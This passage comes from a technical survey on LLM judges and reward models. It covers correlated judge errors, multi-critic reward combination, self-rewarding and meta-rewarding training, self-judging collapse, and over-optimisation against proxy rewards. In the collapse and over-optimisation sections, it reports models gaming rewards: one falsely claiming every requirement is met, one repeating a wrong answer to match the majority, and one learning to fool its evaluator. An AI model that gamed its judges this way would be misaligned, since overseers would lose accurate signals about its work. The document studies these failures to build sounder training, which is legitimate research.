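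variance of the mean's error = [J s² + J(J − 1) r s²] / J² = s² [1/J + (J − 1)r/J].

Averaging independent judges would give s²/J. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable:

J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)r].

| Correlation r | 5 judges are worth | 20 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
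| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A panel can be equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, where r is the average correlation between its judges. Kohli used the same formula, which comes from survey statistics. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the MNLI panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Halving the correlation would make the nine judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

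Optimisation makes the remaining error more harmful because it searches for responses that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for best-of-n sampling. If v is the variance of the mean's error and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v log n)

on average, apart from a constant for the prompt. Take s = 1 and r = 0.6. With the best of 32 responses, the bound is 2.6 for one judge, 2.2 for five and 2.1 for twenty. With five judges and 1,000 responses, it is 3.1. Going from five judges to twenty therefore makes up for only a small part of the added risk from a longer search. Reinforcement learning can be worse, because the policy may move to responses on which the judges' errors are larger than the ones used to estimate v.

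### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Each judge's error on a response can be split into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is its own. If the parts are independent and each judge's own error has the same variance,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The shared part appears in the first line but not in the second. Judges with large errors of their own can disagree a lot and still have a reliable average. Judges with a large shared error can agree closely on a wrong score.

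For example, suppose three critics give a plain answer 5, 6 and 7, and an answer formatted as a list 7, 8 and 9. The list may really be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and every critic may add two points for a list. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing calculated from them, including the mean, the minimum and the disagreement, can distinguish the two.

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot separate a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. If the true quality were higher by any amount h and every judge's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same, so adding more judges of the same kind does not help. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as a developer averages more reward models from the same source, the best policy trained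 on the mean approaches the quality of a policy trained on the source's average reward. The part of the gap due to random differences between the models shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of models. If the source's average reward is biased towards lists, the policy will be too.

Finding an error that the critics share requires either outside information, such as human votes on some of the responses or a program that checks answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise. Human votes can't reveal errors that the voters also make.

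Noise in an outside measure can also look like an error the judges share. If the measure underrates a response by one point, every judge appears to have overrated that response by one point. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. They calculate each judge's apparent error against both measures and take the covariance between the two sets of results, so that the measures' noise cancels. In simulations, this recovered a true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002. Two similar language models would be a poor choice for the two measures because their errors are probably related.

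### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first tested up to four reward models from three families on responses by two small language models, using another reward model as the measure of quality. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. When the judges picked the best of 32 responses, going from one judge to four cut the overstatement of the chosen response's score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The choices themselves improved less, with the loss in quality compared with the best available response falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The comparison used only one judge as the single-judge baseline, so part of the difference may reflect which judges were in the group rather than how many there were.

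A second test tried all 31 possible combinations of five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem. On the 120 test problems, averaging all five models' scores selected a correct solution 10.0% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a perfect judge.

| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
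|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Penalised mean | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariance | 10.8% |

No combining rule differed reliably from the mean, and the gap between 10.0% and 10.8% is a difference of one problem. The group of five judges chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its choices less.

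These tests involved small models, and the language model solved only about 3% of the mathematics problems per attempt. No people rated any responses. The researchers also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error for the mathematics task, but they had only 80 pairs of responses and estimate that a useful result would take about 100,000. A good outside measure was also hard to find. Two reward models they considered had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same ensemble depending on which reward model served as the reference.

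### Critics for different parts of quality

A reward model trained on several kinds of preference can judge one of them poorly, and averaging similar judges cannot solve this problem. In the experiment on Anthropic's data described earlier, a reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels preferred harmful responses much more often than one trained only on harmlessness labels. Training specialised critics for helpfulness and safety keeps the two kinds of preference separate, but the developer must then decide how to combine their scores.

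The simplest way to combine critics is a weighted sum of their scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and another scores 6 and 8. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the unsafe answer scores higher, 6.9 to 6.6. The developer could raise the weight on safety, but an unsafe answer could still score higher if it were helpful enough.

Some reward models learn how to weight the scores they combine. ArmoRM scores a response on several attributes, and a small network weights these scores according to the prompt, so safety can count more for a question about explosives than for one about poetry. The combined score is still easy to trace back to the attribute scores, but the learned weights can reproduce any bias in the preferences they were fitted to.

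A constraint avoids the trade-off by setting a threshold. If an answer needs at least 5 for safety, the answer that scores 2 is out, however helpful it is. In reinforcement learning, developers can apply the threshold to the average instead:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average safety ≥ t.

The training algorithm raises the weight on safety while the average is below t and lowers it once the average is above. This still allows some unsafe answers if others are safe enough to compensate, so a strict limit needs a check on each answer. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a check for accuracy, counting secondary rewards, such as those for length and format, only if the answer's accuracy score is positive. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a judge on four rewards, sets a target for each and shifts weight towards those furthest below their targets.

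The weights a developer sets may not be the ones training applies. One training algorithm, GDPO, divides each reward by its standard deviation within a group of responses to the same prompt before adding the rewards. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2 and length has a weight of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for accuracy and 0.05 for length because the responses are all about equally long. The effective weights are 2/0.5 = 4 and 1/0.05 = 20, so a difference in the length reward counts five times as much as an equal difference in the accuracy reward. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* adjusts for correlations between the rewards, but its effective weights also differ from the chosen ones, and the weight for length can even be negative.

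Giving a goal more weight in the reward can also make a model worse at it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce diagrams of business processes. When 60% of the reward depended on correct syntax, a Llama model's syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another weighting. The model had come to produce only a narrow range of outputs, most of which broke the rules.

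*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains a separate policy for each reward and then averages the policies' parameters in whatever proportions the developer wants. The developer can therefore choose how to balance the rewards after training, and can change that balance without more training. The averaged policies sometimes outperformed policies trained on a weighted sum of the rewards.

Recent multi-agent designs add more critics with narrower roles. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined signals for correct answers, similarity to a reference, format and reasoning steps, and subtracted a penalty for repetition. Several of the "agents" that produce these signals rely on simple programs, such as one that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters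 solved 19.6% of grade-school mathematics problems after ordinary GRPO training, 22.2% after training with two agents and 29.9% with four.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come at the expense of other abilities, but their results are less clear. With four agents, the trained model's RewardBench score fell from 0.553 to 0.527 on safety and from 0.659 to 0.610 on reasoning. Its score on ordinary chat was below 0.2 with or without the agents, far worse than guessing between two responses, so the test may not have measured its judgement properly.

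### Combining critiques into training data

Developers can also combine critics once, to create training data, and then run only the critic trained on it. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, called MultiCritique. The researchers collected 32,100 responses to a wide range of requests. Four language models, GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B, criticised each response separately. The researchers did not let the models discuss their critiques because in early tests the models were easily influenced by one another, which could reduce the variety of faults they found.

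Each critique listed specific faults, giving the location, description, suggested correction and severity of each. GPT-4 sorted every item from the four lists into one of seven quality categories and merged the accurate items into a final critique. Unlike an average of scores, this can keep a valid point that only one critic raised. But GPT-4 was also one of the four critics, so it can produce a false criticism and then classify it as accurate when merging the lists.

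For reinforcement learning, the researchers needed pairs of better and worse critiques. They checked GPT-4's opinion of which critique was better by having four smaller language models each revise the original response eight times with each critique. They kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs, about 19,700, guided the final stage.

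The resulting 7-billion-parameter critic scored 75.7 on CriticBench, a benchmark of critiques, compared with 78.8 for GPT-4 and an average of 55.6 for other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning contributed only 0.5 points of that score, though it added 6.3 points on another benchmark. Testing critiques by revising the response is closer to an outside measure than a vote among critics is, because a false criticism will often make a response worse. A program checked revised mathematics answers against the correct ones, but another reward model scored all other revisions, so a critique that encouraged longer or better-formatted answers could pass the test without identifying a real fault.

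## How can a model be trained to judge better by judging its own judgements?

Training a judge usually takes labels from people or from a stronger model. Self-rewarding training is meant to need very few of these labels. One language model answers prompts, scores its own answers and learns from the scores. Because the same model does both jobs, developers hope that it will become a better judge as it becomes a better writer. In a later method, the same model also acts as a meta-judge, which evaluates judgements instead of answers.

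### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) began by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a small set of human data: 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For the judging examples, they had a model score several answers to the same prompt and explain its scores, then kept the evaluations that ranked the answers in the same order as humans had.

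The model then produced its own training data. It wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5, three times, giving points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Training with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers produced the next model, which repeated the process.

GPT-4 judged the model's answers to be better after self-training. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% before self-training to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The researchers also found improvement in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. The answers more than doubled in length, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

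The model's judging improved much less. Before it saw any judging examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on examples drawn from human rankings raised this by 13.6 points to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points, raising it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The pairs the model made for itself contained no judgements, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that it judged slightly better because it had become better at following instructions in general. They expected the improvement to level off.

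In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model's agreement with human rankings fell from 63.2% before the first round to 61.5% after the last. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth. As the answers improve, the differences between them shrink and more of them get close to full marks, so the model learns less and less from a judge that stays the same.

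### Meta-Rewarding step by step

Wu, Yuan and colleagues responded by training the model on its judgements as well as its answers. They first fine-tuned the Llama 3 model on the human-ranked judging examples from the earlier project. They then ran four rounds of training, each with 5,000 prompts.

In each round the model writes seven responses to every prompt, about 35,000 in total. It then judges each response 11 times, giving up to 385,000 judgements. Each judgement consists of reasoning and a score out of 5, and the response's final score is the average of these scores.

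The simplest next step would be to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. But the judge favours long answers, so the responses would grow with every round. Wu, Yuan and colleagues therefore treat responses with similar scores as equally good and use length to choose between them:

- preferred response = the shortest one that scores at least (1 − ρ) × S_max + ρ × S_min
- rejected response = the longest one that scores at most (1 − ρ) × S_min + ρ × S_max

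S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt, and ρ sets how wide the two groups are. If the scores run from 3.0 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the preferred response must score at least 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 4.08, and the rejected one at most 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 3.72. The table applies the rule to seven invented responses.

| Response | Average score | Characters | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
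| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | |
| B | 4.5 | 2,100 | |
| C | 4.1 | 1,700 | Preferred |
| D | 3.9 | 1,500 | |
| E | 3.7 | 2,400 | Rejected |
| F | 3.4 | 1,900 | |
| G | 3.0 | 1,200 | |

Without the rule, the model would learn to prefer A to G, and A is 1,400 characters longer. With the rule, it learns to prefer C to E, and C is 700 characters shorter. However, C and E differ less in quality than A and G, with a score gap of 0.4 instead of 1.8. In the experiment's last round, responses averaged 2,212 characters with ρ at 0 and 2,003 with ρ at 0.4.

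The judge trains on judgements of only one response per prompt, the one whose 11 scores vary most. Judgements that all give a response a 4 differ little in accuracy, but if the scores range from 2 to 5, some must be wrong, and training can favour the better judgements.

The same model now acts as the meta-judge. It reads the prompt, the response, the scoring rubric and two of the judgements, explains which judgement is more accurate and names a winner. Eleven judgements form 55 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders because it may favour the judgement in one position. Each win is also weighted to offset this bias. If 60% of wins go to the judgement shown first, a win in the first position counts 0.4 and a win in the second counts 0.6.

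A program converts the wins into an Elo score ε for each judgement by maximising

sum over all pairs of B_mn × log σ(ε_m − ε_n),

where B_mn is the weighted number of times judgement m beat judgement n. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to judgements instead of responses. The judgement with the highest Elo score becomes the preferred one and the judgement with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The meta-judge also turned out to favour long judgements, so the researchers dropped pairs in which the preferred judgement exceeded a length limit.

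In the first two rounds, DPO then trains the model on both pairs of responses and pairs of judgements. The third and fourth rounds use only pairs of responses.

### Whether the judging improved

The answers improved more than under self-rewarding training with the same kind of length rule. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. The untrained Llama 3 model scored 22.9%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
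|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

GPT-4 picked all these winners, without human judges. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts and also uses GPT-4 as the judge, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Most of Meta-Rewarding's lead over the baseline on AlpacaEval appeared in the fourth round, when the model was trained only on responses. An improved judge could have picked better pairs in that round. But the length rule also differed, with ρ set to 0.4 for Meta-Rewarding and 0.1 for the baseline. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because raising the baseline's ρ to 0.3 increased its score only to 35.8%.

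Wu, Yuan and colleagues also tested the judge directly, measuring how often it agreed with GPT-4 on 170 fixed pairs of responses. In another test, each judge ranked seven responses to a prompt, and GPT-4 compared the judge's first choice with its last. The final column shows agreement with human rankings of 580 responses to 190 prompts.

| Judge | GPT-4, fixed pairs | GPT-4, judge's own pairs | Human rankings |
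|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3 | 55.95% | 55.80% | 62.81% |
| After the human-ranked examples | 51.48% | 61.66% | 63.20% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 52.97% | 64.44% | 61.48% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 55.05% | 61.57% | 66.64% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 57.44% | 64.50% | 62.96% |

By the end, the meta-judge made almost no difference on pairs that the judges chose themselves (64.50% against 64.44%), which resemble the pairs used in training. Meta-Rewarding led by 4.5 points on the fixed pairs, but that is only about eight of the 170 pairs. Agreement with people rose to 66.64% after the two rounds that trained the judge, then fell to about the untrained model's level. Wu, Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing difference between the model's own responses and the human-written ones in the test. The evidence that Meta-Rewarding produces answers that GPT-4 rates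 highly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a lasting improvement in judgement.

When the meta-judge compared two judgements with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time after one round of training. By then it was hardly comparing the reasoning, and DPO was training the judge to give higher scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds. Position bias also grew. When two judgements had equal scores, the meta-judge chose the one shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

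Inflated scores make it harder to tell good answers from better ones. If all seven responses score between 4.6 and 5.0, the thresholds for preferred and rejected responses are only 0.08 points apart. Wu, Yuan and colleagues say that both the inflated scores and the position bias limit further progress.

### What the same model can add

A round of Meta-Rewarding uses the model's weights, a set of prompts written by another model, and random sampling. None of these contains new information about what people prefer, so any improvement has to come from making better use of the information already in those weights.

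A model has some room to improve by judging its own judgements. Sampled judgements contain random errors, so one judgement of the beach summary might not mention that it leaves out the bicycle trip, while the other ten do. Training on the better judgements can make a single judgement as reliable as a vote among several. Recognising a good judgement may also be easier than writing one. A model that overlooks an arithmetic mistake may see it when comparing two judgements, one of which points it out.

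Neither effect corrects a mistake that the model makes consistently. A model that overrates long answers will write judgements that reward length, approve those judgements as a meta-judge, and learn to write more of them. This is an extreme form of the shared error described in the previous section, because the judge and the meta-judge are the same network. Adding another layer to check the meta-judge would not help if the same model did that too.

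A small experiment shows how much outside information can matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and asked three language models to do the same. The models first worked alone, then compared the main points of each critique with those in a person's critique of the same responses.

| Meta-judge | Alone | With a human critique |
|---|---|---|
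| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

Each of the 49 critiques is worth 2 points, but the gaps are far larger than that. GPT-4o-mini with a human critique did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

Using different models as meta-judges brings in some new information, though they can still share biases. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys several such schemes. In one, a panel of models scores each judgement and discards those below a threshold, which raised precision on JudgeBench by more than 15%. In another, meta-judges that selected or combined other models' judgements had about the same biases as single judges, except for modestly less position bias. The survey lists cost and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt as unsolved problems. For example, Yuan and colleagues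 found that before their model saw any judging examples, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with one scoring prompt and 26.6% with another.

### When self-judging collapses

If one network both answers and judges, every update to its answers also changes its verdicts. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety prompts, reversed some of its correct verdicts, and used GPT-5 as the standard for both answers and verdicts.

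With no reversals, 84.8% of the model's verdicts matched GPT-5's at the start, and the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. When 80.6% of verdicts matched, the answers barely improved, and when 72.1% matched, the share of good answers fell by 13.3 percentage points. The level of agreement below which answers got worse depended on the model and the task.

The researchers then repeated the 72.1% run with a frozen judge. Both runs shared the first update and the damage it caused. Over the next two rounds, the share of good answers fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed. Nearly all of this further decline came from a loop in which bad verdicts led to updates that made later verdicts worse.

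*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a simple form of this collapse in a model trained to check its own responses against a list of requirements. The model can get more reward by meeting the requirements or by saying more often that it has met them, and nothing in ordinary training favours actually meeting them. Without safeguards, the model drifted towards answering "yes" to every item. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

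Rewards based on consistency can fail in a similar way. Some methods have a model answer a mathematics problem many times and reward the answers that match the majority. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model trained like this learned to put the same wrong answer in the answer box every time, so that every answer matched the majority. Training that rewarded confidence also collapsed, and in those cases the model got worse at programming and general knowledge too.

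Self-training can collapse for reasons other than a faulty judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on competitive programming rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The paper attributes the fall to the policy narrowing around a few rewarded patterns and losing its broader programming skills. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) nevertheless identifies the verifier as the common bottleneck, because self-training fails when bad model-generated data gets past it.

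*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports more favourable results. It rewards a model's responses according to how a language model, the evaluator, answers questions about them. On tasks with checkable answers, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and having the model evaluate itself did no noticeable harm. With long training, the model learned to fool the evaluator, but stopping early or including a small number of correct answers prevented this.

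Zhu and colleagues propose a way to protect the judge without freezing it. They take 16 questions with answers and calculate which changes to the model's weights would alter its verdicts on them. They then remove half of the part of each training update that points in those directions:

g′ = g − ½ Pg,

where g is the original update and Pg is the part that would affect the verdicts. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model shows the benefit. Under ordinary self-rewarding training, its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, and with the protection it ended at 84.4%. Three stronger models, which had not been collapsing, ended within 0.3 points of their unprotected results. The method slows the judge's decline but cannot correct errors that the judge had from the start, and even the protected 3-billion-parameter model finished worse than it began.

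### Meta-judges trained on outside labels

Three projects give the meta-judge something to learn from besides the model's own opinions.

| Project | Outside labels | What the meta-judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Preference labels and checked answers | Whether the verdict is right |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for analyses of proofs | Whether the reported faults exist |
| MetaRM | Critiques written by people | Whether the critique makes the right points |

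Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model with 27 billion parameters to filter the judgements of DeepSeek-GRM, the critic that writes its own criteria and votes. It takes the prompt, the responses and one of the critic's judgements, and predicts whether the judgement picks the same response as the label. Some of its training examples were judgements by the finished critic, so they included the kind of mistakes it would need to catch. When the critic votes 32 times, the meta reward model normally keeps the 16 judgements it rates highest. Eight votes with this filter averaged 72.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for 32 votes without it.

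Stricter filtering had opposite effects on two of the benchmarks.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, all 32 votes | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Critic, best 16 | 63.2% | 70.3% |
| Critic, best 8 | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Critic, best 1 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary reward model | 66.7% | 57.9% |

As the filter keeps fewer votes, the results move towards those of an ordinary reward model. This suggests that the meta reward model partly judges the responses directly instead of examining the critique. Its training allows this, because it can predict whether a verdict is right by working out which response is better. Using it may then be much like adding a different kind of judge to a panel. The critic reached 91.6% on PPE Correctness with a single judgement when Liu and colleagues gave it the correct answers, and neither kind of judge otherwise came near that score.

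DeepSeekMath-V2 checks the reasons directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs for them and had mathematicians score a sample. At first the verifier's reward depended only on its output format and on how close its score s′ came to the expert's score s:

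reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|).

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that misses the skipped case but invents an algebra mistake can also give 0.5, and it receives the full reward of 1. To close this gap, mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those scores and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating m:

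reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

The invented algebra mistake now gets a rating of 0, and the whole reward falls to 0. With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and those quality ratings, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing better analyses.

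The project also shows why self-assessment needs its own training. When the model that wrote the proofs assessed them in the same response, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately describes its flaws gets a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets nothing. According to human experts, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it used a very large search that checked each candidate proof 64 times.

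Proofs suit this method because a reported gap is either there or not. For general chatbot answers, a critique can be flawed in less obvious ways, even when the verdict is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' critiques with human ones on pairs from HelpSteer3. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with flawed reasoning.

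The project's critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as a human-written critique. Few datasets include human critiques, so a meta reward model called MetaRM learns from those that do and predicts the bonus for the rest. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques produced a worse critic than giving no bonus at all. With MetaRM, a 7-billion-parameter critic's accuracy improved on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 points, but training took 26% longer.

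MetaRM needs regular updates because the critic's writing changes as it learns. A frozen copy became steadily less accurate during training. Zhu and colleagues found that freezing the judge prevented a collapse, but the updates they stopped were of a different kind. Their self-rewarding judge changed only as a side effect of learning to answer, whereas MetaRM learned from fresh comparisons with human critiques.

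### Where the chain of judges ends

A meta-judge can be wrong, and any model used to check it would need checking too, so the process must end with human labels or a program that checks answers. A meta-judge can still reduce the number of human labels needed.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, automatic labelling eventually replaced human labelling. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If majority votes confirm enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof gets their score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a perfect score of 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. Shao and colleagues used this process for all the labels in their last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that the labels agreed well with experts' opinions. However, a flawed proof would still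 get a 1 if every analysis missed the error.

Outside mathematics, developers lack data on whether people accept a judge's reasons, because most datasets for testing judges record only whether people agree with the verdict. *Counsel* (2026) collects human evaluations of both the verdicts and the critiques that language models write about AI agents' work in two areas, so that developers can train meta-judges on these evaluations.

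## What happens to real quality as a model is optimised against a judge?

Quality usually rises at first, but with enough optimisation it can fall while the judge's score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues found this in their summarisation project. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and human labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

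Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. As the policies moved further from the starting model, labellers' approval fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Eventually the predictions became negatively correlated with human preference. One policy moved 250 nats from the starting model, a distance that best-of-n sampling would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples per post to reach. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce text that the original model would practically never write.

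The same problem occurs with metrics that are not learned. ROUGE, an older metric, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries according to either ROUGE or a reward model. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also matched labellers' preferences less often as the summaries improved, falling from about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained model to about 50% of pairs from the policy trained on human feedback. The reward models matched labellers' preferences on 62% of those latter pairs.

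### Formulas for the rise and fall

To measure such curves precisely, Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model instead of labellers. The judges they trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each judge and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. As the measure of distance they used the square root of the KL divergence:

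d = √KL.

They found that the gold score R closely follows

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d).

The number a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how strongly the losses grow with distance. Both depend on the judge and the method.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). The gold score therefore peaks at a²/(4b), when the divergence is a²/(4b²) nats. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. The table shows the whole curve for these values.

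| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, the best of 16 samples achieves 90% of the possible gain. Quality falls only slightly when the number of samples is several times the optimum, but the best of 60,000 is about as good as the best of four.

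For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. It reaches zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gold score is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7, or about 7 nats. With b = 0.25 it comes at about 400 nats. Because the ratio a/b is in the exponent, a small error in estimating it can move the predicted peak a long way. Raising b from 0.25 to 0.275 halves the divergence at the peak, to 195 nats. The same change in the best-of-n formula only moves the peak from 4 nats to 3.3.

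Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Many changes to a policy add divergence without affecting its score, so a safe divergence limit for one method can be wrong for the other. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that people rated summaries from the two methods about equally when the average reward was the same.

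### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Random errors alone can explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but in the simplest case they can't explain why it falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then

expected quality = proxy score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Harder selection never lowers expected quality, but expected quality rises only half as much as the proxy score.

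Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may learn to reward length without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps. On this reading, b measures how poorly the judge generalises to unfamiliar responses. The researchers did not think their models could deliberately deceive a judge, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

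### Judge size, data and repeated labelling

Larger judges allowed more optimisation. In the best-of-n experiments, a and b changed smoothly with the judge's size. In reinforcement learning, a stayed almost constant and b fell as the judge grew. More training data also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times did not.

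Policy size mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also about the same.

Training a new judge on fresh labels partway through should delay the fall. If a developer divides a distance d into k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same in every round, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

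R = d (a − b log d + b log k).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 yields a gold score of 1.2, while four rounds of d = 1 yield 1 each, or 4 in total. This assumes the distances add up and each new judge is as good on its policy's responses as the first was. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

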